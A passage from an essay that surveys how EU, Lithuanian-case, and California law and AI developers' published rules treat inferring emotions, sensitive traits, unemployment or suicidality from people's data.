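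However, the guidelines rule out software that looks for burnout or depression among staff, because lawmakers meant the medical exception for things like therapeutic devices, not for general checks on well-being. An employer may not use such software even if he is as worried about his staff as a sister is about her brother, though she may look for signs of depression in him herself.

The European Commission reads the ban as covering only biometric data, which here means data about someone's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from an employee's keystrokes, but not software that infers it from the words she types. This distinction makes some sense if the worry is accuracy, since words reveal more than faces do, but less if the worry is power, because an employer who learns of her anger from her emails can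 punish her just as easily.

It is also unclear how the ban treats software with another main purpose, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a program that transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The Commission's guidelines discuss a related case, systems that look for aggression in a football crowd. Such a system may also pick up the emotions of the security guards, but the ban doesn't cover it because it isn't aimed at them. Whoever uses it must still try to avoid screening the guards and make sure they aren't harmed if it does. Rumbold and Wilson similarly distinguish between setting out to infer something and being unable to avoid inferring it.

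### Sexuality, religion and politics from the body

Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's religious, philosophical or political beliefs, trade union membership, race, sex lives or sexual orientation. Recital 30 of the EU AI Act restates this ban without giving a reason, but the Commission gives some in its guidelines: others can extract such facts without a person's knowledge, somebody might refuse a person a service because of their supposed race, and sorting people this way violates their dignity.

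These reasons apply even when the system is right. A landlord who wants to keep out gay tenants can do more damage with software that identifies them correctly. The emotion ban responds largely to fears that software misrepresents people, while this ban also protects people whom accurate software would expose.

The guidelines exclude from the ban sorting people by their clothes and accessories, such as scarves or crosses, or by their activity on social media. A cross round someone's neck is much better evidence of Christianity than the shape of his jaw, so this distinction fits a concern with accuracy. It also fits a concern with choice, since people can choose whether to wear a cross but not what their face looks like. Applying Hanin's question about reasonable precautions would give a similar result, but with less support for allowing inferences from social media, where people find it hard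 to tell what they are revealing.

This ban comes closer than the emotion ban to treating the inference itself as wrong, because it applies even if a company promises not to act on the result. But it applies to deliberate inquiry, meaning systems that sort people in order to infer these traits. It also omits health, pregnancy and unemployment. The emotion ban doesn't cover these either, since under the guidelines, identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition. An employer who used a camera to spot illness would have to consider data protection law instead.

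A third part of Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. The lawmakers' examples of such traits include nationality, level of debt and type of car, so the police could not use AI to treat Jones's pickup truck the way Tim did. The police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. The guidelines criticise a tax authority's hypothetical profiling tool for relying on inferred information that is "non-objective and hard to verify". A human detective may still suspect a man because of his debts, but would struggle to get a warrant on that basis.

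This ban generally does not cover a business that profiles its customers to protect its own finances, unless the business is doing police work or has a legal duty to look for particular crimes. The same profile is more dangerous to a person when the state creates it, because the state can imprison him.

### The amendments of 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but left its bans on inferring emotions and sensitive traits unchanged. From 2 December, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

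Lawmakers wrote in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same law under its official title, that such systems "enable abuse at scale". They had not mentioned scale in the recitals about emotions and sensitive traits. The new ban on sexual images covers realistic depictions but not cartoonish ones, which fits Munch's view that people mind the picture itself, regardless of the evidence behind it. Making a fake picture is a different wrong from exposing a secret, because the picture need not reveal anything true.

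The amendments also delay the rules for emotion recognition outside work and education. Such uses, like a shop reading its customers' moods, aren't banned but count as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on testing and oversight. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the deadline for these systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

Another change lets more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias in their systems, if this is strictly necessary. They must not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Lawmakers thus accepted that a company may hold intimate facts about people under these limits.

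Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply these rules. About a year after the first bans took effect, another article in the series, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### When the clue counts as the secret

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, sexuality, beliefs and a few other matters. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether this protection covers data that reveal such a fact only indirectly.

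The case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, people who received public funds had to declare their interests and those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the authorities published the declarations online. The authorities sanctioned one man for failing to file his. Readers can often deduce a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. So the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*. Wiggin adds that the judges thought a narrower reading would create unjustified distinctions between types of sensitive data.

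The ruling doesn't require anybody to have made the inference, and it doesn't make it unlawful for a neighbour to read the declaration and draw the obvious conclusion. The GDPR doesn't cover thoughts or purely personal and household activities, so it doesn't apply to the sister either. It places the duty on whoever stores or publishes the clues. Munch and Mainz doubted that people who disclose facts are generally responsible for what others infer, because they often can't foresee those inferences. But the Lithuanian authorities could easily have foreseen what a partner's first name would reveal.

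Taken literally, the ruling could make almost any data sensitive, since a list of groceries may hint at an illness or a religion. It is unclear how strong the hint has to be. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. The dinner guest's refusal of wine is a far weaker clue. Unemployment isn't on the list of protected facts, so a company that worked out the brother's situation from his questions would have to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, but not the extra ones for sensitive data.

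In November 2025, a leaked draft of the Commission's plans for the GDPR would have limited this extra protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly. The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published later that month and instead proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems after developers have tried to keep them out. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law, did not change the Court's broad reading and, apart from narrow exceptions such as the one for bias checks, left the GDPR as it was.

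### Showing people what a company has concluded

California's main privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes, abilities or the like. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask what a business holds about them are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself and used public sources.

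This rule removes some of the secrecy without forbidding a business to infer anything, so Mainz could accept it. The man whose chatbot silently takes him to be unemployed could find out by asking what the company has on file, provided that it had put the conclusion into a profile. He might not be able to have it deleted, because California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business can argue that it didn't collect an inference it made itself.

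The law applies only to businesses above a certain size, such as those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information only if the business collects or processes that information to infer characteristics about them. So California's lawmakers gave weight to scale and to whether a company sets out to learn something, which are both relevant to the comparison with the sister. The law doesn't cover a shopkeeper who wonders whether a regular customer is pregnant, for both reasons.

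Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify inferences before making them, not only to reveal them afterwards. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, they apply this demand to inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, as well as to the shaky ones used in important decisions. A company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for such an inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
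- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Suppose an insurer wanted to use the brother's questions about lentils to set his premium. Even if the insurer showed that its software was right 95 per cent of the time, it could still fail, because people who ask for recipes don't expect an insurer to judge them by what they cook. A right that required only accuracy would protect him less as the software improved. But somebody has to decide what counts as an acceptable basis for an inference, and Mainz would decide very differently from Rumbold and Wilson.

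Nobody asks the sister for such a justification. She could probably give one, but noticing that he knew what was on television is not a statistically reliable method. The proposal makes more sense for an organisation that chooses its method in advance and applies it to thousands of people, because the organisation has time to test the method and can be asked for the results.

### Laws that tell companies to respond

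Other lawmakers worry that companies will ignore what their users reveal. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet people's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.

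SB 243 requires less inference than a duty to detect suicidal users and children would, though people sometimes describe it as one. It concerns suicidal thoughts that users express, for example by typing that they want to die. A man who gives away his possessions and asks about bridges may not have expressed such a thought, though software still has to recognise indirect expressions. For minors, the duties depend on what the operator knows, so an operator that never tries to work out its users' ages may have fewer duties than one that does. OpenAI's age prediction goes further than this law requires. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also goes a little further, since it requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts.

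Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying the users. The referral goes to the user. Lawmakers wanted the chatbot to notice a problem and tell the person, as Popovici did at the ice hockey game, but they didn't require it to tell anyone else.

These laws are hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine always wrongs people by inferring intimate facts about them. Preventing a suicide might justify an infringement, as Rumbold and Wilson would say of the sister who helps her brother, but legislators who thought the inference was a serious wrong would probably have asked for more safeguards before requiring companies to look for signs of despair.

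### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude. One of its central tests is to ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjust for how Claude differs from such a person.

The document lists several differences. Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, see the wider situation or remember earlier conversations. It may be unable to pause and consult a colleague. It talks to enormous numbers of people, and people work hard to trick it. Copies of the same model have the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake compounds.

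This resembles the test of changing one feature at a time, except that it starts with a good human professional and considers all the differences at once. Suppose a conscientious budget adviser gets the brother's questions about cheap dinners, weekday lunches and late rent. She would suspect that he had lost his job, suggest something inexpensive and perhaps mention that help with rent is available, without saying what she suspected. Claude could start from her approach. But it can't ask him again next week, and millions of copies might misread the same clues in the same way, so it has more reason than she does to treat the suspicion as a guess.

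However, that argument from correlation is about mistakes, so it gives Claude no reason to hold back when the guess is right, which is when the man is exposed. The test also depends on which professional one imagines, because a doctor, a detective and a shop assistant are allowed to infer very different things, and a chatbot may play all three roles for one person in an afternoon.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't forbid inference about users. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, which requires inferring something about them. It also wants Claude to consider explicit and implicit signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions from indirect or inconclusive evidence. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and says that businesses using Claude may not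 direct it to violate users' privacy illegally.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also asks the assistant to address what users imply as well as what they say, without overstepping. Its privacy rules mostly concern people other than the user. The assistant should not reveal private information about someone even if it is available online, and should refuse to compile comprehensive profiles of private individuals or help someone monitor them. So it should presumably refuse the man who uploads three years of his former girlfriend's posts and asks whether she is pregnant, even though every post was public and he was asking about only one woman.

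OpenAI had earlier written a rule specifically about inferring traits from a speaker's voice. Its system card for GPT-4o, a safety report from August 2024, used "ungrounded inference" for conclusions that the audio can't support, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or occupation, and "sensitive trait attribution" for conclusions it plausibly can support, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for the first kind and hedge its answers to the second. In the company's tests, the model gave the desired response 84 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent for an early version.

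The two categories match the two complaints about accuracy, since an ungrounded inference may misrepresent a speaker and a grounded one may expose him. OpenAI was stricter about guesses that the evidence couldn't support, which is reasonable for a model that people may believe too readily. But a refugee hiding his nationality has more to fear from a correct, hedged guess about it than from a baseless guess about his intelligence. The rule also covered only what the model said, not what its activations represented or how that affected its other replies.

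| Rule | What it restricts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emotions at work and in education | Inferring from biometric data, with exceptions that limit who may use the result | Unreliable science, discrimination, intrusiveness and unequal power |
| EU AI Act, sensitive traits | Inferring from biometric data | None in the recital; the Commission cites discrimination, dignity and people's lack of knowledge |
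| EU AI Act, crime prediction | Inferring the risk solely from a profile or personality traits | People should be judged on what they have actually done |
| GDPR, as the Court read it in C-184/20 | Storing, publishing and using data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly | Sensitive facts need the same protection when the data only hint at them |
| California's privacy law | Keeping inferred profiles secret from the consumer; some uses of sensitive information | Consumers should have control over their information |
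| Right to reasonable inferences (proposal) | Inferring and using, unless the company can justify both | Companies are not accountable enough for high-risk inferences |
| California's SB 243 | Failing to respond when users express suicidal thoughts or the operator knows they are minors | Protecting vulnerable users |
| Anthropic's constitution | Using unfounded assumptions about age; helping to violate users' privacy illegally | Good professional conduct, adjusted for scale, correlated copies and limited information |
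| OpenAI's Model Spec | Stating private facts about others; compiling profiles of them | Protecting people's privacy |
| GPT-4o system card (2024) | Stating traits inferred from a voice | Biased or inaccurate conclusions, and surveillance |
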